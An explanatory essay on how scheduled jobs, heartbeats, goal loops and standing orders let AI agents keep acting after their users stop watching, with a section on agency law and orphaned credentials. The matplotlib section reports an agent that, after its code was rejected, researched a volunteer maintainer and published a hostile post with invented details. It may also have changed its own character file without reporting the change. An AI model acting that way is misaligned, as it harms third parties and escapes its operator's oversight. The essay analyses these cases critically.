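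Unlike an ordinary recurring job, which runs until something stops it, a self-paced loop ends if the agent stops scheduling new rounds. If a Claude Code user asks for a repeated task without giving an interval, the model chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round. Anthropic says that if the agent ends a round without scheduling another or stopping the loop, the software wakes it once more after about 20 minutes, and the loop ends if the agent again schedules nothing.

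A *heartbeat* wakes the agent at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing. Unlike the price check, it has no defined task and might lead to an email, a purchase or nothing. OpenClaw's half-hourly check-ins were heartbeats. In the older design, OpenClaw ran them in the agent's main session, so the agent could draw on its whole main conversation, which an isolated job could not. If nothing needed doing, the agent replied with a fixed phrase, and OpenClaw dropped the reply when it contained little else. This spares the user 48 useless messages a day, but a quiet heartbeat then looks the same to the user as one that has stopped working.

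OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later upgrade that turns each existing heartbeat monitor into an ordinary job that the user can edit. The job keeps its history, and a monitor that was switched off stays off. Each heartbeat now has its own prompt and schedule in the same list as the price check, which should make it easier to find.

Claude Code also has something close to a heartbeat. If a user starts a loop without a prompt, the agent continues unfinished work from the conversation, looks after the current code change and then does cleanup. Anthropic rules out new initiatives beyond these tasks and allows irreversible steps only where they continue something the conversation already authorised.

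A heartbeat that runs every half hour starts 17,520 model runs a year, compared with 365 for the daily price check. Hermes can reduce the number of model runs by running a small script first and calling the model only if the script finds a change. The buyer could have the script compare the price with 40, but the script might misread a redesigned page and never call the model, which might have read it correctly.

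### Jobs inside a session and jobs outside it

Claude Code's loops belong to a session and fire only while the program is open and idle. Closing the terminal normally stops them, though a user can keep them going by moving the session to the background. When *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) described the feature in March, closing the terminal erased the tasks permanently, and recurring tasks expired after three days. Recurring tasks now expire after seven days, and resuming a saved session restores fixed-interval tasks that haven't expired. The developers have loosened both restrictions within about half a year, so anyone relying on them should check the current limits.

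Other jobs exist outside any session. Anthropic also offers local scheduled tasks in its desktop app, which start a new session at each run. Unlike its cloud tasks, they run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Hermes and OpenClaw store jobs on the machine that runs the gateway, and the jobs survive a reboot. If the gateway runs on a server, the buyer's price check continues after the buyer closes every window on a laptop.

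A job that runs outside a session can still depend on one. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, archiving a session switches off every job bound to it, and restoring the session doesn't switch them back on. When a user deletes a local task in Anthropic's desktop app, the file with its instructions stays on disk. The file does nothing because its schedule is gone, but a person or agent who finds it later might mistake it for a current instruction.

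### How long schedules last

The table compares recurring jobs under default settings. GitHub Actions, a service from the code-hosting company GitHub, runs programs on a timer or after an event, and developers also use it to start agents. The ChatGPT and Gemini rows describe the features as they worked when OpenAI and Google introduced them in 2025.

| Product | Default expiry | Missed runs | Who can list and delete |
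|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in a session | Seven days after creation, following a last run | No catch-up if the session was closed; one late run if it was busy | The user, by asking the agent |
| Claude desktop app, local task | None | One catch-up run for the latest miss in the past seven days | The user; the agent can list and pause tasks but not delete them |
| Claude, cloud task | None, but stops on certain account or connection problems | Runs don't depend on the user's computer | The user, on the scheduled tasks page |
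| ChatGPT | None announced | Runs don't depend on the user's computer | The user |
| Gemini | None announced | Runs don't depend on the user's computer | The user |
| OpenClaw | None, but switches off a job after repeated errors | Catches up after an outage, with a delay for jobs that call a model | The owner or an administrator, for any job; an isolated run, at most its own |
| Hermes | None | One catch-up run, however long the outage | The user, or the agent in an ordinary chat |
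| Cloudflare Agents | None | Skips an interval run if the previous one is still going | The developer's code; end users only if the developer adds the option |
| GitHub Actions | 60 days without repository activity, in public repositories only | GitHub may delay or drop runs under heavy load | People with write access to the repository |

The Cloudflare row differs because Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* is written for programmers who build agents. Their code determines what happens at each run, including whether to call a model. Cloudflare shows how to build an agent that deletes itself after 24 hours, but programmers have to add that feature themselves.

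GitHub's rule comes closest to testing whether anyone still cares about a job, but it checks for activity in the repository, not in the schedule or its reports. A forgotten job in a busy public project can therefore run for years. An agent that saves a daily price log to the repository creates activity itself, and developers have long used automatic commits to keep idle schedules running. The rule doesn't apply to private repositories, where a firm would probably keep its purchasing code.

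The seven-day limit in Claude Code counts from the day a loop is created, so the loop ends whether or not its user still reads the reports. Attentive users have to create the task again, which is a nuisance, but this is the only default in the table that reliably ends a forgotten job.

### Missed runs and stuck runs

A missed run can do harm if it starts late. Anthropic warns that a local task due at 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day, and advises users to write a time limit into the prompt. An agent that runs a price check late might buy at a price that changes an hour later.

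An interrupted run is harder to handle, because a purchase may or may not have gone through before the machine stopped. Hermes marks such a run "unknown" and doesn't repeat it, though the next scheduled run starts as usual. Nous Research states that its records can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once. The scheduler has a record that the run started, but only the supplier has a reliable record of the order.

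A run can also get stuck. In Anthropic's desktop app, a task that needs permission for an action waits until somebody opens its session and answers. The app skips a run if the previous one is still in progress, so one unanswered request could presumably block a recurring price check for weeks. OpenClaw stops an isolated run after 60 minutes unless the user has set another limit. It also tries to close browser tabs and processes that the run left open, but it ignores any failure to close them, so a background script could keep running.

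Hermes handles the cancellation of a scheduled script better than the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested. It ends the script and everything the script started, including background programs. If the job runs an agent, Hermes interrupts the model at the next opportunity. Pausing a job has no effect on a run already under way.

OpenClaw and Hermes handle repeated failure differently. OpenClaw waits longer after each error, up to an hour, and eventually switches the job off and notifies its owner. Hermes keeps trying, and after three failures in a row its message suggests that the user fix, pause or remove the job. OpenClaw's documentation uses this supervision to justify creating new jobs already switched on, because a job waiting for approval may go unnoticed forever, whereas a failing job triggers a notice. This argument holds as long as somebody reads the notice. A notice sent to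 a chat the owner no longer opens is hardly more visible than a disabled job, although OpenClaw still switches the failing job off.

All of these safeguards work only if the software can detect the failure. A Hermes agent can mark its run as failed by starting its reply with a set marker, but only if the model detects the error. If the agent misreads the price and reports the wrong number, the run counts as a success.

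### Ten weeks of the price check

Suppose the buyer's job runs daily on a company server, under Hermes with the default settings. This time the buyer has written a careful prompt: open the supplier's page, and if the price is below $40 and the order history shows no order in the past 30 days, buy 100 units, then send a one-line summary.

The price stays at $42 for three weeks, and no instance buys anything. The buyer reads the first 14 summaries, then stops opening that chat.

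On day 22 the supplier redesigns the page and starts selling the part in boxes of ten, at $395 a box. A person who had read "$42" every morning would notice the change at once. The instance that starts on day 22 has never seen the old page or the old price, so nothing looks different to it. It might read $395 as the unit price and buy nothing. It might divide by ten, get $39.50 and order ten boxes for $3,950. Or it might get the price right but still type 100 into a quantity field that now counts boxes, which would buy 1,000 units for $39,500. Hermes would record each of these as a successful run.

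Say it orders ten boxes. The next 30 instances find that order in the history and buy nothing. On day 53 the order is more than 30 days old, so that day's instance buys ten more boxes. After ten weeks, the job has run successfully 70 times, and every instance has followed the prompt correctly. The job has sent 70 summaries, 56 of them unread, and the firm has spent $7,900.

The choice of product would have changed this outcome more than any instance did. A Claude Code loop would have run for the last time on day 7, before the redesign. A task in the desktop app would have stopped when the buyer handed back the laptop. A schedule in a public GitHub repository with no other activity would have ended after about 60 days, when both orders had already been placed. OpenClaw would have kept running the job, as Hermes did, because no run produced an error.

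None of the 70 instances could tell that the buyer had stopped reading, partly because nothing recorded it. Hermes marks a report as delivered when the chat service returns evidence that it accepted the message, which can happen even if the chat has been abandoned.

Six weeks of unread summaries might also suggest that the reader is gone, but a single one doesn't, and each instance sees only that day's run. The continuity option would add the previous report but not show whether anybody had opened it. And since scheduled runs are supposed to work unattended, an instance has no reason to find silence odd.

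Even a reply to the report might not stop the job. By default a Hermes report doesn't become part of the chat's history. If the buyer had answered "we don't need this part any more", the reply would have gone to the agent in the chat and not to the next morning's run. The chat agent can remove the job, but if it had only said thanks, the price check would have run again the next day with the old prompt.

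An agent is more likely to notice that the buyer is gone if the job posts into one continuing conversation. Later instances might have a long series of unanswered reports in their context, and a capable model could well remark on it. But a satisfied buyer would also leave the reports unanswered, so the silence wouldn't show that the buyer was gone.

The software around the model is better placed to check whether a job still has a reader, because it exists across all the runs. OpenClaw already distinguishes a user's activity in a session from that of its own scheduled jobs, and counts only the user's activity when deciding whether a session is stale and a new one should start. A scheduler could use the same information to check for a reader, although a buyer who reads without typing would look absent.

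The buyer could also have written the prompt so that the agent asks once a month whether to continue and removes the job if no answer comes. This could work in OpenClaw, which allows a run to remove its own job. But the instance that asks will have ended before the answer is due, so it would have to leave a dated note that later instances know to read, and the buyer's answer would have to reach the same place.

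## Standing orders and objectives with no end date

An agent can complete a small job, such as a scheduled price check, every morning. A buyer could instead give it a whole responsibility by writing "keep us stocked at a low price" in a file that every new instance loads. No single purchase would complete that instruction, because the stock would run down again.

A standing order is an instruction with no fixed last run. A task has a last step, so "buy 100 units today if the price is below $40" ends when the agent places the order or decides not to. A schedule only sets times, and its eight o'clock entry would start a different job if somebody changed the prompt. A standing order states the purpose of the work and what the agent may do. It may mention a time, but it needs a timer to start the work.

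The distinction is blurry, because the buyer's daily check has no end date and already works much like a standing order with a very narrow scope. The instruction "keep us stocked" leaves the agent more to decide for itself.

### The parts of an OpenClaw standing order

In OpenClaw, the user writes each standing order as a "program" with four parts. The *scope* lists what the agent may do, and the *triggers* are the times or events that should start its work. *Approval gates* mark the actions that need a person's consent first, and *escalation rules* describe when the agent should stop and ask for help.

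OpenClaw's first example is a weekly status report. The agent may gather figures, write the report and send it to the people who need it. A scheduled job starts the work every Friday at four. Ordinary reports need no approval, but a person has to review anomalies. The agent escalates if a data source is down or a figure is more than two standard deviations from its norm. Among other prohibitions, it may not hold back a report because the numbers look bad.

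OpenClaw loads the order into each session from AGENTS.md, along with a few other files with fixed names. It doesn't load arbitrary files from subfolders, so a user who keeps a long order in a separate file has to refer to it from AGENTS.md. OpenClaw loads the fixed-name files by default, even when a script starts the agent for one unrelated job. An agent started just to rename some files will also have the purchasing order in its context.

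OpenClaw recommends that the timer's prompt refer to the order instead of repeating it, so that one edit to the file changes every later run. But someone can delete one without the other. Deleting only the timer leaves the order in every context, where an agent in another session might act on it. If someone deletes only the order, the timer still wakes an agent each morning to follow instructions that no longer exist.

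The whole order, including its gates, is text for the model to read. A line that forbids purchases above $4,000 works only as long as the model follows it, whereas a limit at the firm's bank would block the payment. OpenClaw also advises starting with narrow authority and widening it as trust grows, reading the agent's logs every week, and updating the orders as needs change, all of which depend on a person coming back. The template has no line for an end date or for who takes over if the owner leaves.

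### Loops that run until an objective is met

Some objectives do have an end, but nobody can tell in advance how many steps they will take. Programmers often handle these by running an agent in a loop with the same written objective each time. The best-known version is the Ralph Wiggum loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*. Software developer Geoffrey Huntley shared it in July 2025, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes its simplest form as one line of shell script that feeds a file called PROMPT.md to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit, and repeats forever.

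Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED. Like a scheduled run, every round starts with an empty context, so he prompts the agent to read the language's specifications and a to-do list, choose the most important item, implement it, test it, update the list and save the code. He limits each round to one item because he finds results worsen as the context fills.

Nothing in the loop checks whether the language is finished, and the script keeps starting agents even if the to-do list runs out. Huntley watched the output himself, and several times he deleted the list and ran a separate planning prompt to produce a new one. He warns that users will sometimes wake to code that no longer compiles, and will have to choose between reverting to an earlier version and writing new prompts to repair it. Even with that attention, he took a month to notice that his specification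 defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which had wasted a lot of time. His planning prompt also has the agent write specifications for missing library modules, so the agent can lengthen its own list.

By May 2026 two of the main coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, had built such a loop, with added stopping conditions, into a `/goal` command. Willison (2026) described the Codex command as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, published on 30 April. The command was experimental at first, and OpenAI later switched it on by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*). Anthropic added its command to Claude Code in a version released on 11 May, according to the technology site Inventive HQ.

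The two products differ on who decides that the work is done. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that in Codex, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the test of completion. When a turn ends, the harness prompts the model to continue if the goal is still active and within its budget and the user hasn't typed anything new. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* adds that the model doing the work may mark the goal complete, but only after comparing it with concrete evidence such as test results. Only the user or the system can pause or clear the goal.

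In Claude Code, a separate model decides whether a goal has been met. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the harness sends the goal condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. That model returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the working model gets the reason as guidance for its next turn. The judging model can't open files or run commands, so it can judge only from what the working model has brought into the conversation.

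Each method misses a different kind of mistake. Suppose the goal is to have 300 units in stock, and the agent reads the stock level from an outdated spreadsheet. Claude Code's judge would see the figure 300 in the conversation and probably accept it. Codex's model could check the warehouse system instead, but it already chose the spreadsheet once and may well do so again.

| Arrangement | Who judges that the work is finished | What else can end it |
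|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | Whoever is watching, if anyone is | Someone stops the script, or the machine shuts down |
| Codex goal | The model doing the work | The user clears it; the token budget runs out; the model hits a blocker that needs the user |
| Claude Code goal | A separate, smaller model | The user clears it; the judge finds the condition impossible; certain errors that only the user can fix |
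| OpenClaw standing order | Nobody, because it has no finished state | Someone removes the text and any timers that refer to it |

Neither `/goal` command works for an instruction like "keep us stocked", because the software clears the goal as soon as the condition is true. If the warehouse holds 300 units on Monday, the goal ends that day, and the software does nothing when the stock falls in March. An instruction to maintain something needs a standing order or a scheduled job.

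A goal in Claude Code can still run for a long time unattended. Users can write a limit, such as 20 turns, into the goal's condition, but only if they remember to. Running out of credit clears the goal, but a temporary overload does not. When someone resumes a session, an unfinished goal returns with its turn count, timer and token total reset to zero.

Anthropic has added one limit to Claude Code that depends directly on the user's presence. If a goal has been waiting on a background program for half an hour while the session is idle, Claude Code prompts the model to check on the program, then again at longer intervals. After three checks, it stops until the user sends another message. Earlier versions had no cap. This limit comes closer to detecting an absent user than the seven-day limit on loops does, because a message from the user resets the count.

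### A gate, a report and a reason with nobody behind them

An approval gate protects an absent user only if silence counts as a refusal, which is usually the case when the harness enforces the gate. Setting a goal in Claude Code doesn't change the permission settings, so in manual mode the program still asks before running any command the user hasn't already allowed. If the user sets a goal on Friday evening, the program may stop at its first question and wait until Monday. The user loses a weekend of work, but nothing happens without their approval.

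A gate in a standing order can have the opposite effect. In one of OpenClaw's examples, an agent drafts a firm's social media posts. The owner must review every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. Because the approval depends on days and not reviews, from day 31 the agent may publish without asking, even if the owner has never opened a draft. A careful model might hesitate if it had never received a review, but the wording doesn't require it to. Making the approval depend on 20 reviewed posts would be safer, because an absent owner would never review them.

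Escalation has a similar weakness, since it ends with a message to the owner. OpenClaw's finance example requires an immediate alert for any single item above $500, and its monitoring example requires escalation when a delivery channel has been offline for more than two hours. If the agent has no other channel, the alert can't arrive. The examples generally limit the agent to three attempts at a failing step before it escalates, but OpenClaw gives no rule for what to do if nobody answers. The next trigger starts a new run, which may make three more attempts unless it finds a record of the failure. An agent that wakes every half hour could make 144 attempts in a day.

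The better rules specify what the agent should do while it waits. For example, after two failed retries, the finance agent must report the failure rather than guess. If the buyer's order contained such a rule, an agent that couldn't interpret the supplier's new page would send a message and buy nothing. The message might go unread for months, but the firm would save its money, and a parts shortage would eventually lead somebody to investigate.

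Gates and alerts don't help when the agent correctly does work that nobody needs. OpenClaw's instructions require the agent to verify each piece of work, for instance by checking that a file exists or that a message arrived. A weekly report for a committee that has stopped meeting passes every check. Detecting the problem requires knowing why somebody wanted the report, and standing orders often omit the reason because it was obvious when the user wrote them.

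Huntley had a similar problem with software tests. Later rounds of his loop couldn't see the reasoning behind a test, so he had the agent write down why each test mattered. He found that the notes helped later instances decide whether to delete a test, change it or fix the code. The buyer could likewise add that the firm needs the part for a particular pump. An instance that can see the production plan could then work out that the firm has stopped making the pump. An instance without access to the plan couldn't check whether the reason still applied.

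### "Keep us stocked at a low price"

OpenAI advises against goals with a vague finish line, such as "Make this better", because the model can't reliably tell when it has succeeded. The buyer's broad order has the same problem. If it doesn't say how much counts as "stocked" or what "low" is measured against, each morning's instance has to decide. Monday's instance might compare the price with last month's average, and Tuesday's with the lowest price it can find in the order history. With the $40 rule, any colleague can check whether the agent's purchase followed the instruction.

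The broad order works better when the market changes. Suppose the price of the part rises everywhere to $55 and then settles at $52. An agent following the $40 rule would never buy again, and the firm would run out. An agent with the broad order would probably treat $52 as low by recent standards and buy, as an attentive buyer would.

A stock target can also do better when the need ends. Suppose the firm stops making the pump, the supplier's price stays at $39.50, and the buyer no longer reads the reports. An agent following the earlier prompt, which allows an order of 100 units if there were none in the past 30 days, would buy every 31 days. It would place 12 orders a year and spend $47,400 on parts that nobody uses. An agent told to keep 300 units in the warehouse would check the stock, find that nobody has taken any parts, and buy nothing.

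This works only if the agent has access to the real count. An agent that estimates use from past purchases would find a year of regular orders and conclude that the firm needs more. So it matters less here whether an order is worded vaguely or precisely than whether it depends on something that changes when the need disappears.

The drawback of the broad order is its scope. Keeping the firm stocked might seem to justify opening an account with a second supplier, accepting a substitute part, or signing a one-year contract to get a discount. The $40 rule gives no reason to do any of these. The buyer can rule out such actions in writing, but only the ones they think of.

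A standing order that could run without the buyer's attention might let the agent buy this part from this supplier, up to 100 units a month, and only when the warehouse holds fewer than 300. If the price rose above $40, the agent would need the purchasing manager's approval and would not buy without a reply. If the page or the unit of sale changed, the agent would report the change and not order. The standing order would end on 31 December unless the purchasing team renewed it. These limits bring it most of the way back to the $40 rule, because the discretion that makes a standing order useful in a changing market also needs someone to watch it.

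### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent with very broad standing instructions published a hostile post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement through its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun. Willison noted the day after the post appeared that the maintainers had labelled the underlying issue as a good first one for newcomers.

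Shambaugh closed the proposal. The project requires any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand it. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past contributions and personal information and published a post that blamed his decision on prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. He says the post also presented invented details as fact.

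Six days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduced the operator's account in a follow-up post. The operator said the agent ran on OpenClaw, on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and had instructions to find bugs in scientific open-source projects, fix them and submit the fixes.

The operator's instructions lacked most of what OpenClaw recommends for a standing order. Their scope included any scientific project open to outside contributions. The agent controlled its own triggers, because the operator had told it to set up and manage scheduled reminders for almost everything, including replies to comments. There was no approval gate. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

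The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. As a result, the agent's reports were public as soon as it wrote them. Most were harmless. Rathbun's *Afternoon Ops* (2026), published late on the same day as the hostile post, covers website tools, two small fixes worth attempting, and a new account that the agent couldn't finish setting up. But the attack on Shambaugh appeared on the same blog, and the operator says they didn't review it beforehand.

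A second file, SOUL.md, described the agent's character, and OpenClaw loads it at every session, as it does AGENTS.md. The file described the agent as a god of scientific programming. Under the heading "Don't stand down", it advised the agent to push back against people who try to intimidate it. It also told the agent to look for an answer itself before asking, not to be an "asshole", and not to leak private information. The file invited the agent to edit it as the agent learned, but required the agent to tell the user about any change.

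Nobody has established who wrote the combative lines. In a passage of the statement that a commenter quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the operator says they can't tell when some of the lines were added to the file. The operator suspects changes made after the agent connected to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If the agent added the lines, either it failed to report the change or the operator missed the report. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others.

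The operator describes their supervision as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally but did not shut it down. The agent's next post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), ends with a plan to watch for a response from Shambaugh, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, keep contributing, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. The agent then apologised, and Shambaugh found no further attacks. The agent left the hostile post online and, as its original instructions required, kept submitting code to other projects.

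Much of this account comes from an anonymous person with a motive to play down their part. The best independent evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out a message from the operator telling the agent to retaliate. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target of the attack. If the operator did direct or approve the post, the example has little to do with inattention.

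On the likelier account, the operator was still available but had stopped paying close attention. They controlled the machine, had the authority to change the instructions, and answered when the agent wrote to them. Requiring approval before publishing would have put the draft in front of someone who could reject it, although an operator who kept telling the agent not to ask might have approved it unread. In the case of the buyer who has left the firm, nobody would be there to respond to a request for approval.

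Outsiders had few ways to step in. The operator had rotated the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing, and the software ran on a machine that Shambaugh couldn't identify. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account soon became inactive.

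## Whether permission to act outlasts the person who gave it

MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to run, had the right to run it and controlled the accounts it used. But when the buyer leaves the firm, the wish behind the price order and the legal authority to place it can end on different days. The technical ability to place it, which depends on passwords, keys and accounts, can outlast both.

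Suppose the firm stops making the pump in March, the buyer leaves on 30 April, and nobody changes the supplier password until the end of September. The job, which orders parts every 31 days while the price is low, can place four or five more orders after the buyer leaves, at $3,950 each. In April the buyer still has the firm's permission to purchase parts, though the firm no longer needs them. By June nobody with that permission is directing the orders, but the supplier's website still accepts the login.

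The technical ability to act can also end too early. If the IT department closes the account on the buyer's last day while the firm is still making pumps, the job stops and the firm may run out of parts.

### How the law ends an agent's authority

The common law, which judges have built up case by case, had to address this problem long before software existed, because a merchant could die while an agent abroad was still buying for them. American lawyers usually begin with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common-law rules that courts often follow, though it isn't legislation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) includes the provisions on how an agent's authority ends.

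An agent has *actual authority* when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. Because authority depends on this belief, it can outlast the principal's wish. If a merchant tells an agent abroad to buy goods, then changes his mind and tells nobody, the agent may still have authority to buy. The table lists what ends actual authority.

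| Event | Section | When actual authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| An individual principal dies | 3.07 | When the agent has notice of the death; as against an outsider the agent deals with, when that outsider has notice |
| An organisation that is the principal closes down | 3.07 | When the process of closing begins, unless other law provides otherwise |
| An individual principal loses mental capacity | 3.08 | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it |
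| Circumstances change | 3.09 | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent |
| The principal revokes the authority | 3.10 | When the agent has notice, even if the principal had promised not to revoke |

Older rules put more of the risk on agents and outsiders. Chest of Books' *Revocation Of Broker's Authority* describes a Vermont case, Davis v. Windsor Savings Bank, in which the defendant paid money to an agent without knowing that the principal had died. The estate's administrator recovered the money from the defendant because death ended the agent's authority, whether or not anyone knew.

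The previous Restatement had a similar rule for mental incapacity, under which authority could end without the agent's knowledge. It gave the example of a principal who is insane for eight hours, which leaves the agency intact, but no guidance for a day, a week or a month. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* suggests that the drafters may have chosen eight hours to reassure readers that an agent's authority continues while the principal sleeps.

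Under the current rules, authority lasts until the agent has notice, so the principal bears the risk that news reaches the agent late. *Apparent authority* also protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority. Under section 3.11, it can continue after actual authority has ended, and it stops when the outsider's belief is no longer reasonable.

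*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the English case Drew v Nunn (1879), in which a man had presented his wife as his agent and then became insane. His insanity ended her actual authority, but he still had to pay a trader who kept dealing with her without knowing of his illness.

In the price case, the firm is the principal and the buyer is its human agent. The buyer's actual authority ends when they leave the job. But the supplier has filled orders from this account for months and hasn't heard about the departure, so it can probably insist on payment for the June order. A short email to the supplier in April would have put the firm in a much better position.

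### Orders designed to outlast their maker

The law also lets people grant authority that survives their own loss of capacity, through a written document called a *durable power of attorney*. A person with early dementia might use one to let a daughter pay the bills later. Section 3.08 of the Restatement ends an agent's authority when the principal loses capacity, but makes an exception for these documents.

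An agent's power normally ends when the principal dies. But under the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, an agent who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the death can still bind the principal's successors. The Michigan Legislature's *Principal and agent relationship* has a similar rule for principals serving abroad in the armed forces, whose deaths may go unreported for some time.

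A *power given as security* can outlast the person who gave it. For example, a borrower might give a lender the power to sell a machine if the borrower stops paying. Under the Restatement, the borrower normally can't revoke this power, and it can survive the borrower's death if the debt does. The power protects the lender's interest, so it doesn't depend on the borrower's continued consent.

In a *trust*, an owner transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for other people (the beneficiaries) under written terms. Trusts commonly continue for years after the owner's death. The trustee has legal duties to the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee neglects those duties, and a court can replace a trustee who dies or resigns. If the terms stop making sense, a court can often change them.

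Like a trust, the buyer's standing order is a written instruction that continues without its maker, but it has no trustee with duties, no beneficiary entitled to complain and no court supervising it. Trusts can safely outlast their makers partly because the law ensures that someone living can object.

### What it takes for an agent to notice

Except when an organisation closes down, every rule in the table depends on what the agent knows or ought to conclude. A human purchasing clerk would probably learn of the buyer's departure without trying, perhaps by seeing the empty desk, hearing colleagues talk about the end of the pump line or having an email returned. The looping script only reads a price and compares it with a threshold.

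A scheduled job can receive word that its principal has left without using it. Suppose Monday's report comes back with a message that the buyer no longer works at the firm. The scheduler may log a failed delivery, but Tuesday's instance won't receive the message. Whether "the agent" has notice then depends on whether the term means only Tuesday's instance or the whole system, including its logs. If it means the whole system, one could also ask why the log counts and the firm's staff directory doesn't.

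Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, identifies a related difficulty with an agent's duty to keep the principal informed. This duty covers facts the agent knows or should know, and it is unclear how to determine either for an AI system. Researchers are still trying to find out what information models contain and whether their outputs reflect it accurately.

Software can supply some of the missing notice. Before each run, the harness could look up the buyer in the staff directory and not start if the buyer has left. This would catch resignations and most deaths, but not a buyer who has lost interest in the order, because the directory entry would stay the same.

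Applying Section 3.09, on changed circumstances, takes judgement as well as information, because the agent has to work out what the principal would want now. Kolt notes that agents are already expected under the Restatement to interpret instructions and reasonably infer what the principal wants. A model with access to the production plan might rightly stop buying pump parts, but one that infers too readily that the parts are no longer wanted might also stop during an ordinary two-week shutdown. When the evidence is mixed, the agent should ask before buying, which again raises the problem of who will answer.

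### Instruments, agents and legal actors

The Restatement's rules don't apply directly to the software. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes the Restatement's position that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A legal agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. Powell expects truly autonomous systems to challenge that definition.

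On this view, whoever uses the price check program places its orders, much as a typed letter comes from the person at the typewriter. This is a sound way to prevent firms from blaming their software. Blycha and colleagues point to a 2024 case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But unlike a typewriter, the program can act again the next day without anyone using it. The law doesn't require an instrument to have notice, even when it continues work for which an agent would have needed notice.

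Legal scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI systems. An earlier version of Kolt's article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), describes an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents at common law, but lists scholars who would treat them as "constructive agents". It also suggests reconciling the two views by treating the case for applying agency law as stronger the more autonomous a system is. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) emphasises that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, whereas software doesn't.

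Whether the price check counts as a legal agent or as the firm's instrument affects who pays for unwanted parts. If it were a legal agent whose authority had ended, the firm could argue that later orders didn't bind it, and the supplier would have to rely on apparent authority. Treating the program as an instrument makes it easier to hold the firm responsible, which seems fair because the firm can switch the program off and the supplier can't. An earlier version of Kolt's paper quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most problematic, because principals don't answer for acts beyond an agent's authority.

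The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) covers proposals to go further. One would amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. Another would treat AI agents as "legal actors", which could have duties without being legal persons. Such a scheme could include a duty to stop when authority lapses, although someone would still have to give the system the relevant facts. According to the review, this debate draws heavily on the common law and leaves out civil law, religious law and other traditions.

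In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid rather than apply it directly, which they think is the wrong approach. They look to software engineering for ways to avoid those harms, including the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. For the price check, the supplier's API could reject the firm's key after the buyer leaves. This would enforce the rule on revocation without anyone deciding what the agent knew, but the firm would still have to tell the supplier that the buyer had left.

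The supplier can also withdraw permission. In March 2026 a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping assistant on Amazon, reasoning that users' consent wasn't enough once Amazon had revoked Perplexity's access. An appeals court lifted the ban in August. It found that the user was probably the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, because the assistant ran through the browser on the user's computer. The court did not decide what would happen if the assistant's provider had more control, as it might over a price check that runs in the cloud.

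Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider that follows a user's directions would presumptively have the user's permission, unless it used the access for its own ends. A task that outlives its user fits this test badly, since it may no longer serve the user and may not serve the provider either.

### Credentials that outlive the task

In security, a *non-human identity* is an account, key or token that software uses to access a system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, put "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks for these identities. According to Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?*, the entry covers accounts and keys that still work after an application has been retired or their owner has left.

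The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts AI agents among non-human identities and explains that OWASP's list ranks risks by its standard criteria. The ranking is a judgement about security risk, so it doesn't show how often forgotten agents keep working. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* gives the example of a breach at Cloudflare, where intruders entered through machine credentials that the company should have retired. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10* names three incidents OWASP cites, at Microsoft, the Internet Archive and the login company Okta. All three involved non-human identities, but that alone doesn't show that poor offboarding caused them. OWASP is mainly concerned with attackers, but the forgotten login behind an orphaned price check can cost the firm money even if no attacker finds it.

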